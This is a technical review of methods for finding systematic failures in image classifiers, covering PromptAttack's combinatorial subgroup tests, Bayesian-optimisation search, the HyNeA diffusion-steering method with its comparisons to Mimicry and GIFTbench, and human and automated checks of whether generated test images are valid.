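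*TestifAI* (2026) points out that combinatorial tests of neural networks also assume that most failures involve few conditions. Even if that is true, a test that includes a given pair of values gives a weaker guarantee for a classifier than for ordinary software. A software fault that depends on two values usually appears whenever they occur together, whereas a classifier's fault may only make errors more likely, and the other values in the test may cancel its effect.

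The guarantee also depends on how the tester divides the conditions into attributes, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) explains for models that answer questions about images. If "snowy forest" is one value of a single "scene" attribute, tests that cover every pair of values will include orange cars in snowy forests. They may miss that combination if weather and background are separate attributes.

### Recovering planted faults

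Metzen and colleagues first tested PromptAttack on faults they had planted. They used CLIP to choose between "car" and "truck", and added phrases describing one subgroup, such as "a red car" and "a car with forest background". Pictures that closely matched all the phrases got a higher score for "truck". Planting a fault this way changes the classifier's rule directly, without training that might install a different fault.

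To test PromptAttack, researchers planted 20 faults, each in one of 100 car subgroups. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and at least 16 pictures per subgroup, PromptAttack ranked the faulty subgroup at or near the top. It did much worse with two newer versions of Stable Diffusion, partly because they also applied the car's colour to the background. Every planted fault was a combination of values on the tester's list, so the experiment could not measure how many faults the list would miss.

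### Orange minivans and snowplows

For the main experiment, the researchers tested five ordinary ImageNet classifiers on minivans. They looked for images misclassified as one of 11 other vehicle classes, excluding the classes most similar to minivans. The list of conditions had four viewpoints, four sizes, 13 colours, six kinds of weather and 15 backgrounds, including neutral options, which combine into 18,720 subgroups. Covering every combination of three conditions took 1,230 subgroups and 19,680 pictures, instead of the roughly 300,000 pictures needed to test every subgroup.

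The table shows how often two classifiers gave the wrong answer in each of three subgroups, based on 400 pictures per subgroup:

| Prompt | Wrong answer | More affected | Less affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear view, small, orange, snowy forest | Snowplow | VGG16, 25% | ConvNeXt-B, 1% |
| Front view, sunny, people | Pickup | ViT-L/32, 24% | ResNet50, 15% |
| Front view, large, green, lightning, house | Police van | ResNet50, 17% | ViT-B/16, 5% |

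On a neutral prompt, ConvNeXt-B and ResNet50 answered "pickup" for 3% of the pictures and almost never gave the other two answers.

The snowplow error depends on several conditions at once. For rear views of minivans, ViT-B/16 classified 3% of the pictures as "snowplow" when only snow was added to the prompt, and none when the only addition was small size, orange colour or a forest. With all four additions, the rate was 30% of 1,000 pictures. In a further analysis, at least three attributes were needed to explain most of the variation in snowplow errors, so a search limited to pairs could easily have missed this fault. Metzen and colleagues suggest that snowplows are orange and appear in snowy forests more often than minivans do, and that a rear view doesn't show that the plough is missing.

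PromptAttack doesn't show how far the fault extends. Sixteen subgroups combine orange, snow and forest with different viewpoints and sizes, but the 1,230 tests cover only roughly one of them, so the search can't show whether the classifiers would do just as badly on large orange minivans seen from the front.

ConvNeXt-B labelled 99% of the orange minivans correctly. The researchers reasonably take this as indirect evidence that the pictures show minivans. The same argument fails for the pickups. According to the appendix to *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, each of the five classifiers had a median confidence in "pickup" of between 25% and 34% for its worst subgroup. The classifiers may share a fault, or Stable Diffusion may be drawing vehicles that look like pickups.

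The pictures also don't always match their prompts. Many of the "rear" views are side views, the people are often missing, and "lightning" usually produces a well-lit scene instead of a storm. A developer who tried to fix the pickup error by collecting photographs of minivans near people might therefore collect the wrong ones.

### The check on photographs

Metzen and colleagues searched the LAION-5B web collection for photographs matching the snowplow prompt and selected 16 after checking them by hand. The classifiers labelled six to eight of these "snowplow". ConvNeXt-B was wrong on six, although it had made this mistake on only 1% of the generated pictures. Chance can't explain that difference, even with so few photographs, because six errors in 16 imply a true rate of at least 15%.

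The generated pictures may have been easier to classify than real ones, or CLIP may have retrieved vehicles that looked unusually like snowplows. The researchers report no comparison photographs, such as white minivans in snow or orange minivans in summer. The check shows that the error occurs on real photographs, but not that this combination of conditions causes it.

### Confusing people with apes

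The researchers also tested whether two classifiers trained on ImageNet-21k label people as apes, a notorious error. They defined 12,150 subgroups by age, gender, region, hair and background, and tested 1,371 of them. For old African men with long hair, Mixer-B/16 rated "ape" above the human class in 25% of 1,000 pictures, and the larger Mixer-L/16 did so in 3%. With a neutral prompt, the rate was 0% for both.

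These rates come from comparing only two classes, so the classifiers' top answers may have been a different class. The generated men also looked much alike, and the researchers think the fault probably affects a narrower group than the prompt describes.

### Choosing the next condition from earlier results

PromptAttack chooses all its tests in advance. In *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models*, Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues (2024) instead use the results so far to choose each subgroup to test. They turned an ImageNet ViT-B/16 into a dog detector by adding up its confidence in all the dog breeds. The detector was more than 99% accurate on the validation photographs. Their list of viewpoints, colours, times of day, locations and weather gave 1,344 combinations, or 1,032 after they removed impossible ones such as a sunny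 night.

Bayesian optimisation uses a cheap prediction to decide which expensive test to run next. The program tests ten random subgroups, then fits a formula that predicts the accuracy for any subgroup:

predicted accuracy = b + w_viewpoint + w_colour + w_time + w_location + w_weather.

Here b is a constant and each w is the estimated effect of the chosen value, such as "night". The program generates pictures for the untested subgroup with the worst predicted accuracy, measures the real accuracy, updates the formula and repeats.

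To compare search methods, Le Coz and colleagues first tested every subgroup on 50 pictures, which took about 200 hours on one graphics card. They then ran the searches on the stored results. Bayesian optimisation found all of the worst 10% of subgroups after testing either about 300 subgroups or about 40% of all subgroups; the paper gives both figures. Testing that many would take between 60 and 80 hours instead of 200. A random search of 300 subgroups would find only about 29% of the worst ones.

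Le Coz and colleagues found combinatorial testing hardly better than random selection. But one of their comparisons uses 61 subgroups that supposedly cover every triple, which is impossible because the eight colours, four kinds of weather and six outdoor locations alone form 192 triples. Sixty-one is about the number needed to cover every pair.

Combinatorial testing covers the whole list of conditions, and the same pictures can be used to look for every wrong answer. Metzen and colleagues compared it with an evolutionary search, which creates new tests from the worst earlier ones. When they directed that search at "pickup", it found slightly worse subgroups for that wrong answer but did less well on others.

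A more serious limitation is that the prediction formula adds up the conditions' separate effects. This works well if night and fog each make dogs harder to recognise, but it can't represent a fault like the snowplow error, where most of the conditions have no effect alone. Le Coz and colleagues acknowledge that their search may miss a subgroup that is difficult for unusual reasons. *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded* (2024) instead trains a neural network to choose the combinations, which explores widely at first and then concentrates on areas with many failures.

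Some of the dog failures may also be unfair, because the pictures may not show a dog. Le Coz and colleagues used CLIP to discard pictures that matched another of the 1,032 prompts better than the one used to generate them. But every prompt describes a dog, so this filter can't reject a picture for not showing one.

### Fixed lists and real photographs

A tester can also apply a list of conditions to existing photographs. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, use CLIP to label each photograph with the listed attributes, then look for single attributes and pairs of attributes with high error rates. They used the 202,599 portraits in CelebA, all of which should be classified as "person", to test a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet-21k. The model classified 94.44% of them correctly, and the seven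 subgroups where it did worst all involved hats.

CLIP's labelling mistakes can hide how serious a fault is. By CelebA's own labels, the classifier failed on 69% of women in hats, but by CLIP's labels it failed on only 38%. If p is the share of CLIP's selection that really belongs to the subgroup, then

observed error rate = p × true rate + (1 − p) × rate on the other images.

Gannamaneni and colleagues estimated CLIP's precision by checking 60 images per attribute, and their correction raised the figure from 38% to 61%. The correction assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. The classifier often answered "artifact", probably because of the hat, so some of these failures may be defensible answers.

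If the photographs don't include a condition, the tester has to add it. Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*, found hand-written prompts unreliable for producing test images. They used a generator to turn daytime photographs into night scenes while keeping the objects in place. They first had to fine-tune the generator on real day and night photographs, so this approach is of little help with a condition nobody has photographed.

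### In what sense the failures were unknown

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) distinguish methods that group errors before describing them from methods that start with predetermined attributes. Starting with attributes gives every reported failure a description and lets the tester state which combinations the classifier passed. But even if a classifier gets all 16 pictures of a subgroup right, its true failure rate on that subgroup could be as high as 17%.

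A search over a fixed list can't find a fault outside that list, as Gannamaneni and colleagues say of their own method. If the minivan list had left out weather, PromptAttack could not have linked the snowplow error to snow. Wiles and colleagues found a failure involving crayfish in nets, which PromptAttack could have found only if somebody had thought to put nets on the list.

The snowplow error can still count as an unknown failure mode. It arose in ordinary training, and Metzen says in RSIP Vision's *ICCV Daily 2023* (2023) that the team did not know beforehand which errors it would find. A person supplied the words "orange", "snowy" and "forest", but the search found the combination among 18,720 possibilities. The hat fault is a less impressive discovery, because hats were already on the list and a tester could have measured accuracy on people wearing them.

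A language model can write the list instead of a person. *GH-ESD* instructs one to name all possible reasons why a vision model might fail at a given task.

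## Steering a diffusion model towards failures: HyNeA

A tester can also search for failures without naming any conditions, by using the classifier's outputs to steer the image generator. HyNeA, introduced in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026), does this with a diffusion model. It generates a picture that the classifier labels correctly, then keeps adjusting the generator until the classifier assigns a chosen wrong class. Dunn and colleagues' GAN search worked in much the same way. On ImageNet, HyNeA changed the classifier's label in every test, and people still saw the original class in about four out of five of the pictures they judged.

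### How HyNeA alters a picture

HyNeA builds on ControlNet, a method for giving a diffusion model extra instructions, such as an outline that the picture should follow. ControlNet freezes the diffusion model's weights and adds a trainable copy of some of its blocks, which are groups of layers. Leaving out the class and the denoising step, the output of block j is

zⱼ = Fⱼ(zⱼ₋₁) + γGⱼ(zⱼ₋₁ + c),

where Fⱼ is the frozen block, Gⱼ is its copy, c is the instruction and γ is the strength of the copy's influence. In practice, γ is a set of extra layers whose weights start at zero. The copy therefore contributes nothing at first, and the model generates the same picture as it would without the copy.

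Training a ControlNet normally takes many pictures paired with instructions. To train one to generate failures, a tester would need a collection of failures, which is what the search is meant to provide. HyNeA avoids this by training the copy afresh for each test:

1. The diffusion model turns random noise into a picture x of a given class, such as "hen". HyNeA accepts the picture if the classifier also answers "hen".
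2. HyNeA takes a wrong class t as the target and feeds the classifier's output into the copy as the instruction c.
3. The model generates a new version of the picture, x′, and the program computes the loss L = ‖x′ − x‖ − log P(t | x′).
4. The program calculates how each weight in the copy affects this loss, through all the denoising steps, and adjusts the weights slightly.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the classifier's answer changes.

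The first term of the loss is the ℓ2 distance between the two pictures, which pixel-level tests also use. The second is the cross-entropy, which falls from 4.6 to 0.5 as the classifier's confidence in the target rises from 1% to 60%. The distance term penalizes large changes but sets no limit on them, and neither term measures whether the picture still shows a hen.

Weissl and colleagues call HyNeA "dataset-free" because it needs no examples of failures. But the diffusion model they used for ImageNet was trained on photographs, so HyNeA, like BigGAN, probably has difficulty with scenes that are rare in its training data.

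### Mimicry and GIFTbench

The researchers compared HyNeA with two earlier methods. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weissl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first, Mimicry. Mimicry uses StyleGAN, a GAN that first converts its random input into a list of numbers w, with a separate part for each layer of the generator. The parts for early layers mostly control shape and viewpoint, those for middle layers control texture and finer structure, and those for late layers control colour. In *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), for example, copying the early parts from one face to another transferred the pose and face shape but not the colours.

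Mimicry generates a picture from a list w₀ and checks which class the classifier ranks second. It then generates a list w₁ for that second class and mixes the two:

w′ = κw₀ + (1 − κ)w₁.

The weight κ can differ between parts, so a mixture might combine a hen's shape with a cock's colours. An evolutionary search tries many mixtures and builds new ones from the best.

Mimicry was originally designed to find boundary cases, pictures for which the classifier gives two classes equal confidence. Equal confidence may be the right response to a picture halfway between a hen and a cock. In Weissl, Abdellatif and colleagues' own human study, participants judged the original class still recognisable only 19% of the time for Mimicry's ImageNet pictures. For the comparison with HyNeA, the researchers gave Mimicry HyNeA's loss, so it searched for wrong answers instead of ties. It still had to reach them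 by mixing in features of another class, which makes it difficult to preserve the original label.

The second method, GIFTbench, is the evolutionary search from *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*. It alters the random noise from which Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates a picture. Starting from noise that yields a correctly classified picture, it makes 25 variants by adding small random numbers, generates a picture from each and gives it the score

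confidence in the correct class − highest confidence in any other class.

If a score is negative, the classifier is wrong and the search stops. Otherwise the program keeps the ten best variants and replaces the rest. To make each replacement, it joins the first part of one kept variant's noise to the last part of another's, then adds more random numbers. If the best score hasn't improved, the program doubles the size of the random changes.

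The prompt still names the correct class during the search, but it has less influence. Stable Diffusion has a setting for how closely to follow the prompt, which GIFTbench lowers from 3.5 for the starting pictures to 1.4 for the variants. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* presents this as a way to preserve the label, although it also describes lower values as loosening the connection to the prompt.

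Another problem, according to Weissl and colleagues, is that adding random numbers round after round makes the noise unlike what the model learned to process. The noise consists of 16,384 numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1, so the sum of their squares is nearly always close to 16,384. It exceeds that by more than about 2.6% only once in a hundred draws, but the repeated additions push it beyond this range. GIFTbench limits each number separately, which doesn't keep the whole list typical. Weissl and colleagues report that after 28 rounds, the average in their ImageNet test, a variant is more likely than not to be outside the range. The model may then produce damaged pictures, and the search favours them if they mislead the classifier.

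### A failure in every test

The ImageNet experiment covered ten classes: great white shark, tiger shark, hammerhead shark, electric ray, stingray, cock, hen, goldfish, pizza and teddy bear. The researchers collected ten tests per class from each method, but GIFTbench supports only pizza and teddy bear. They tested the public classifiers WideResNet-50, EfficientNetV2-M and ViT-L-16. In the table, "Evaluations" is the average number of times a method ran the classifier per test.

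| Classifier | Method | Answer changed | Evaluations | Seconds per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | HyNeA | 100% | 25 | 94 |
| WideResNet-50 | Mimicry | 82% | 2,498 | 109 |
| WideResNet-50 | GIFTbench | 100% | 700 | 206 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | HyNeA | 100% | 25 | 98 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | Mimicry | 95% | 2,485 | 110 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | GIFTbench | 100% | 282 | 190 |
| ViT-L-16 | HyNeA | 100% | 17 | 64 |
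| ViT-L-16 | Mimicry | 90% | 2,529 | 121 |
| ViT-L-16 | GIFTbench | 100% | 318 | 213 |

HyNeA needs few evaluations because it uses the classifier's weights to calculate which changes will help. Mimicry and GIFTbench use only the classifier's outputs, so they have to try many pictures, but they also work on classifiers whose weights are secret. HyNeA's advantage in time is much smaller, because each evaluation requires running a diffusion model and backpropagating through it. On WideResNet-50, it was only about 13% faster than Mimicry, which has a much quicker generator.

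With HyNeA, the classifier's wrong answers were always the class it had originally ranked second. With GIFTbench, 75% to 84% of its final answers were outside the original top two, which Weissl and colleagues take as a sign of poor control. Such control matters to a tester who wants to study a particular confusion, but GIFTbench was not designed to target one.

A disadvantage of aiming for the second-ranked class is that it is probably often a close relative of the original class, since seven of the ten classes have such a relative on the list (another shark, for example). A small change to a comb or a fin can then change the correct answer, so a classifier that switches from "hen" to "cock" because the bird has grown a larger comb may be right.

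### What people saw in the pictures

The researchers therefore asked people whether the altered pictures still showed their original class. They made two batches of pictures, each with ten from HyNeA, ten from Mimicry and two from GIFTbench. Each participant saw one batch, marked whether each picture showed the named class ("yes", "no" or "unsure"), and rated its realism from 1 to 5. There were 20 valid responses, 11 for one batch and nine for the other.

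Weissl and colleagues report label preservation of 79% for HyNeA, 29% for Mimicry and 46% for GIFTbench. They don't publish how many answers of each kind they received, but the counts below reproduce their averages and standard deviations exactly if "unsure" counts as half a "yes".

| Method | Pictures | Yes | Unsure | No | Label preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 20 | 155 | 5 | 40 | 79% |
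| Mimicry | 20 | 50 | 15 | 135 | 29% |
| GIFTbench | 4 | 17 | 3 | 20 | 46% |

These percentages are shares of answers. HyNeA's 200 answers cover only 20 pictures, and people looking at the same picture tend to agree, so they tell us less than 200 independent answers would. If 16 of the 20 pictures kept their label, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all HyNeA pictures that keep theirs would run from 56% to 94%. Even so, Mimicry's result is so much lower that HyNeA's lead is hard to attribute to chance.

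The figure for GIFTbench comes from only four pictures, two of pizzas and two of teddy bears. If two of the four had kept their label, the 95% confidence interval would run from 7% to 93%. Weissl and colleagues report a statistically significant difference between HyNeA and GIFTbench (p = 0.009), but many people's judgments of the same four pictures are weak evidence about the other pictures GIFTbench would produce. GIFTbench's developers had people judge many more pictures and found a far higher rate for pizzas. The two methods were also compared on different classes, since HyNeA's average includes sharks and rays. Comparing only the pizzas and teddy bears from each method would have been fairer, though the sample would have been even smaller.

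Agreement between participants was modest, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.34, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If this value is for the question about the class, the counts in the table imply that two people gave the same answer about 64% of the time, compared with 45% by chance. Some of the disagreement may be because many people can't tell similar classes apart, such as electric rays and stingrays. Naming the class in the question may also have encouraged people to say yes to a doubtful picture.

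People also rated HyNeA's pictures as more realistic, with an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for Mimicry and 0.44 for GIFTbench. Part of the difference may come from the generators rather than the search methods, since HyNeA used a recent diffusion model, Mimicry a GAN and GIFTbench a 2022 version of Stable Diffusion. To separate the two effects, the researchers could also have asked people to rate each method's unaltered starting pictures.

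### How many of the failures are fair

A changed answer is a fair failure only if the picture still shows the original class. Multiplying each method's success rate by its label preservation gives a rough estimate of how many fair failures 100 tests produce:

- HyNeA: 100% × 79%, or about 79.
- Mimicry: between 82% × 29% and 95% × 29%, or about 24 to 27.
- GIFTbench: 100% × 46%, or about 46, on two classes and with very large uncertainty.

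This estimate assumes that the pictures in the human study were typical of the rest. It lowers HyNeA's failure count by about a fifth, but HyNeA's lead over Mimicry grows from at most 22% more failures in the raw counts to about three times as many fair ones.

The classifier may also have been wrong on the other 21 of HyNeA's 100 failures. The participants were not asked whether they saw the class that the classifier had named, and a picture can stop looking like a hen without looking like a cock. Such a picture is still a poor test, because it has no clear correct answer to compare with the classifier's.

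How well HyNeA preserves labels also depends on the size of the steps in which it adjusts the copy's weights. Larger steps finish sooner but damage the picture more. In a separate test, very small steps took up to 20 minutes per picture without noticeably improving the picture's quality. Weissl and colleagues chose a step size between these extremes for each dataset, and a tester with a new generator or classifier would have to do the same.

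### The classifier under test chose the starting pictures

HyNeA accepts a starting image if the classifier under test predicts the class that the diffusion model was asked for. The classifier therefore helps decide the correct labels for its own test. Suppose the diffusion model is asked for a tiger shark but draws another kind of shark, and the classifier mistakes it for a tiger shark. HyNeA will then start from a wrong label. If the search changes the classifier's prediction, the new prediction may be correct, but HyNeA will count it as a failure.

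This can happen more easily in the experiment with CelebA portraits. There, the diffusion model receives no instruction about what to generate, so the only label is the classifier's first prediction about an attribute, such as whether someone is smiling. A search that corrects a mistake would therefore score the same as one that causes a mistake.

When two models agree on an ImageNet label, the label is less likely to be wrong, but their agreement isn't a substitute for asking people. In the earlier GAN experiments, people rejected 28% of the starting pictures that a classifier had accepted. The diffusion model is probably more reliable than that GAN, but some of the 40 "no" answers about HyNeA's pictures may be about pictures that never showed the right class.

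The check also excludes pictures that the classifier gets wrong before any search, so the more consistently a classifier fails on a type of picture, the more of those pictures it removes. Suppose a classifier gets every school bus in snow wrong, and the diffusion model generates one. HyNeA will reject it as a starting picture, although it is a better test than anything the search is likely to make from a bus in sunshine.

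Mimicry and GIFTbench discard such pictures too. In the GIFTbench experiments, VGG19, an older ImageNet classifier, recognised 73 of 100 generated pizzas and 87 of 100 teddy bears. The other 27 pizzas and 13 teddy bears were either badly drawn or really misclassified, and a person could have sorted them in a few minutes. Weissl and colleagues don't report how many pictures HyNeA rejected. That number and a human check of the rejected pictures would have shown how often the classifiers fail on the diffusion model's ordinary output.

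### Finding a failure and estimating how often failures occur

HyNeA's 100% is the success rate of a search, not a failure rate of the classifiers. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as three separate tasks. The first of these, which engineers call falsification, needs only one picture x for which the prediction f(x) differs from the correct answer O(x). The third requires the sum

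P(failure) = Σₓ p(x) · [f(x) ≠ O(x)],

where p(x) is the probability of meeting picture x in use, and the bracket is 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 otherwise. A search can find a failing picture whether p(x) is one in ten or one in a trillion.

Strong classifiers still make mistakes, so a powerful enough search will nearly always find one. HyNeA succeeded every time against all three classifiers, so its success rate can't show which is the most reliable. It also couldn't show whether retraining had improved a classifier, unless some searches then failed. The amount of change needed to cause a mistake might be more informative, but it differed little between the three classifiers.

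Testers can look for failures and still estimate their frequency if they know how much more often they have selected each kind of picture than it occurs in use. Importance sampling draws n pictures from a distribution q that favours failures, then corrects for this by weighting each one:

estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ [f(xᵢ) ≠ O(xᵢ)] · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Suppose that 2% of school bus photographs show snow, and a tester collects 50 with snow and 50 without. A snowy photograph has a weight of 0.02/0.5, or 0.04, and any other photograph has a weight of 0.98/0.5, or 1.96. If the classifier fails on all 50 snowy photographs and on five of the others, the estimated failure rate is

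(50 × 0.04 + 5 × 1.96)/100 = 11.8%.

The uncorrected rate in this sample would be 55%. HyNeA's results can't be corrected this way, because nobody knows how likely the search was to reach a given picture or how likely a camera is to produce it.

Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, applied the same principle to real images. Their program, DeepEST, starts from a large collection of unlabelled images gathered where the classifier will be used. At each step it usually favours images that the classifier seems likely to get wrong, for example because its confidence is low or the images differ from the training set, but 20% of the time it picks one at random. People label the chosen images, and DeepEST uses each image's chance of selection to correct the accuracy estimate for the uneven sampling. Across five combinations of network and dataset, DeepEST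 found 5 to 30 times as many failures as existing sampling methods with the same number of labels, and its accuracy estimates were about as precise.

*Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) goes further and says it is meaningless to test a network without considering where it will be used. That is too strong, because a developer can learn something from a single convincing failure. But a developer with a hundred such failures has to decide which to fix first, and how often each one occurs matters for that decision. One way to estimate this frequency is to count the classifier's errors on new photographs that fit a description of the failures, as Gao and colleagues did with AdaVision. HyNeA doesn't produce a description, so a person or another program would have to write one.

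### What the failures add to an adversarial attack

An adversarial attack changes an image's pixels just enough to mislead a classifier. HyNeA's loss would work equally well for such an attack, since it rewards a wrong answer and penalises pixel distance. However, an attack adjusts the pixels directly, whereas HyNeA adjusts a network that influences how the image is generated.

Weissl and colleagues argue that pixel-level attacks mainly measure a classifier's sensitivity to tiny changes, which rarely correspond to failures in use. They want to test whether the classifier generalises to new, realistic pictures whose content varies visibly. According to the project page for *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, failures on such pictures are also easier to interpret and so more useful for debugging.

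The changes are visible. On a standard index of structural similarity, where 1 means that two pictures are identical, HyNeA's altered pictures averaged 0.74 to 0.78 compared with their originals. A barely perceptible change would leave the index close to 1. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) also gives some support for linking this kind of failure to generalisation. It distinguishes ordinary adversarial examples, which leave the range of natural images, from examples that stay within it, and concludes that robustness to the second kind is essentially generalisation.

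But the visible change may not be the cause of the failure. HyNeA uses the classifier's weights in every adjustment, and the trainable copy is a large network that might also add a fine pattern to which the classifier is oversensitive. The picture could then show a slightly different fish even though the pattern is the main cause of the failure. Dunn and colleagues investigated this by giving their failing cases to adversarially trained networks, which are less sensitive to small pixel changes. Weissl and colleagues don't report such a test, or whether the pictures that misled one of their three classifiers also misled the other two.

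Research on attacks has also used generators in a similar way. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) generated misleading images from scratch, described them as a new form of attack, and found that they could transfer to other classifiers trained on the same data. Generating the whole image therefore doesn't by itself make an attack a test of ordinary use. The images may also be hard for people to classify. In *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022), misclassified images found by altering a generator's input looked ambiguous to people, even though the true label had not changed.

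The claim that HyNeA's failures are easier to interpret is plausible but untested. The participants judged whether a class was present and how real the picture looked. Nobody asked them to explain why the classifier failed, or checked such an explanation on new pictures. Weissl and colleagues also don't group the failures, so they find failing cases without identifying a fault.

HyNeA offers an unusual way to look for a failure mode. Each search ends with a trained copy that turns one picture into a failure. A tester could attach the same copy to the diffusion model while it generates other hens from new noise. If the classifier got most of these wrong too, comparing the pictures generated with and without the copy might show what the failures have in common.

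In *SeFaR*, Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026) argue that changes to a generator's internal numbers may not correspond to anything meaningful, so their program instead changes one named feature at a time. It starts with broad features, such as the vehicle in front of a self-driving car, and edits real images with a diffusion model. A model that answers questions about pictures then looks for features that the failures have in common, and the program tests those features separately in the next round. In a driving system that should not accelerate towards a vehicle close ahead, changing that vehicle's colour to blue, green or teal consistently produced failures, and teal was not on the list of colours the researchers had supplied.

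## How generated failing cases are judged for validity

Test generators can make a classifier fail with images that show nothing, so someone has to check what the images show. In *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025) ran four generators against EfficientNetB3, an ImageNet classifier. Three of them changed the classifier's answer for 32% to 43% of the starting images. The fourth, Sinvad, changed it for all of them, but some of the images it produced were plain black. The outcome of a validity check depends heavily on what the checkers look for and which images they examine.

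### Domain, class and realism

A generated picture can go wrong in several ways. It may fall outside the domain, which is the kind of input the classifier should handle. It may belong to the domain but no longer show its intended class. It may also look unlike anything a camera would record. Riccio and Tonella call an image valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the classifier's domain. By that definition an image can be valid although its label has changed. These examples pass some of the checks and fail others:

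| Picture | In the domain | Shows the intended class | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph of a car, given to an animal classifier | No | No | Yes |
| A house number 5, altered until it reads 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| A dog with odd digital changes that people still recognise | Yes | Yes | No |

Researchers disagree about whether a test picture has to be realistic. Riccio and Tonella treat realism and validity as separate, and Dunn and colleagues require only that people recognise the picture. But Weissl and colleagues think a cartoon-like picture is arguably not a valid test, even if people can find the object in it.

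Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) are stricter still in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*. They worked with a power-line inspection company that had used a diffusion model to add Canadian weather to South Korean photographs. They counted a picture as invalid if it had unnatural lighting, extreme colours or objects that made no sense in the scene, because errors on such pictures would never occur in use. They also rejected pictures with snow so dense that even an expert couldn't see the equipment. A real blizzard might look like that, but there is no correct label to check the classifier's answer against.

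The case for requiring generated images to be realistic is fairly weak for ImageNet. Its validation images include toys and drawings, so mislabeling a cartoon hen is a real failure for a classifier that has to label such images. But realism affects what a tester can conclude, because the strangeness of an image may have caused the error, and the classifier may do well on a photograph of the same scene.

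### Five generators and 220 assessors

Riccio and Tonella compared five test generators on handwritten digits, photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet. DeepXplore changes a picture's brightness or covers parts of it, and DLFuzz adds faint noise. Sinvad and the GAN method of Dunn and colleagues change numbers inside an image generator. DeepJanus redraws a digit as curves and moves the points that define them. The researchers found no comparable way to redraw complex photographs, so they left DeepJanus out of the ImageNet test.

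Each search started from an image of a 5, or of a pizza for ImageNet, and continued until the classifier gave a different answer. Each generator supplied 100 failing cases per digit task and 20 for ImageNet, for a total of 1,080. The researchers recruited 220 paid workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Two workers looked at each image and either chose the class it showed or marked it as outside the domain. The researchers used an easy control question to identify workers who weren't paying attention.

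The table gives the results for the digit tasks. The researchers left out pictures if the two assessors disagreed about validity and calculated label preservation only for valid pictures.

| Generator | Handwritten, valid | Handwritten, label kept | House numbers, valid | House numbers, label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
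| Dunn and colleagues' method | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |

A valid image must also keep its original label to be a fair test. Nine in ten of the images Sinvad generated from a 5 were recognisable house numbers, but hardly any of those still showed a 5. If the 5 has turned into a 1 and the classifier answers "1", the test counts a correct answer as a failure.

DLFuzz's 50% on house numbers is harder to explain, because its noise is slight and shouldn't turn one digit into another. The house number photographs are small and blurry, and some include parts of neighbouring digits, so people may have misread many of them even without the noise. Having people label the unaltered photographs too would have shown how much of the loss came from the generators.

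### How the automated validators work

Checking every picture by hand is slow, so Riccio and Tonella also tested two programs that judge validity automatically, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use a variational autoencoder, or VAE, which consists of two networks. The encoder E compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder D tries to rebuild the image from that list. The VAE trains on the same images as the classifier under test, so it should rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. In simplified form, the validator accepts an image x if

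‖x − D(E(x))‖² ≤ τ.

The two programs differ mainly in how they set the threshold τ. SelfOracle fits a curve to the errors on the training images and sets τ so that only a chosen share of such images (0.01% in Riccio and Tonella's case) would exceed it. DAIV needs a second set of images from outside the domain, such as pictures of clothes for a digit classifier, and picks the threshold that best separates the two sets.

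The validators' 84% acceptance rate for the generated images matches an average that weights the three tasks equally, although ImageNet supplied only 80 of the 1,080 images. Weighting every image equally gives 78%.

The validators' verdicts matched people's 78% of the time, averaged over tasks, but agreement was far lower for some generators. On DeepXplore's handwritten digits, DAIV agreed with people on only 10 of 93 pictures. It rejected 65 of the 75 that people accepted and accepted all 18 that people rejected. The training digits have a perfectly black background, so a greyish background raises the reconstruction error even if the digit is easy to read. DeepXplore's brightness changes left some pictures almost entirely black or white. DAIV may have accepted the black ones because a blank picture is easy to reconstruct.

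DeepJanus had a similar problem with house numbers. It turned colour photographs into black-and-white outlines, and the validators rejected nearly all of them. But people recognised a house number in 46 of the 76 pictures they agreed on.

In both cases, the validators measured how closely an image resembled the training images, whereas people judged what it showed. Neither validator checks the label. If an image labeled 5 has been changed into a clear 1, a validator would probably accept it because it looks like an ordinary training image.

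### The ImageNet pizzas

The ImageNet part of the study used VGG16 as the classifier and pizza as the only class. Assessors could choose "pizza", the class VGG16 had predicted, another real-world object, or no real-world object. These are the counts out of 20 pictures per generator:

| Generator | Assessors agreed on validity | Valid | Invalid | Valid and still a pizza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 20 | 18 | 2 | 17 |
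| DLFuzz | 20 | 20 | 0 | 19 |
| Sinvad | 10 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Dunn and colleagues' method | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

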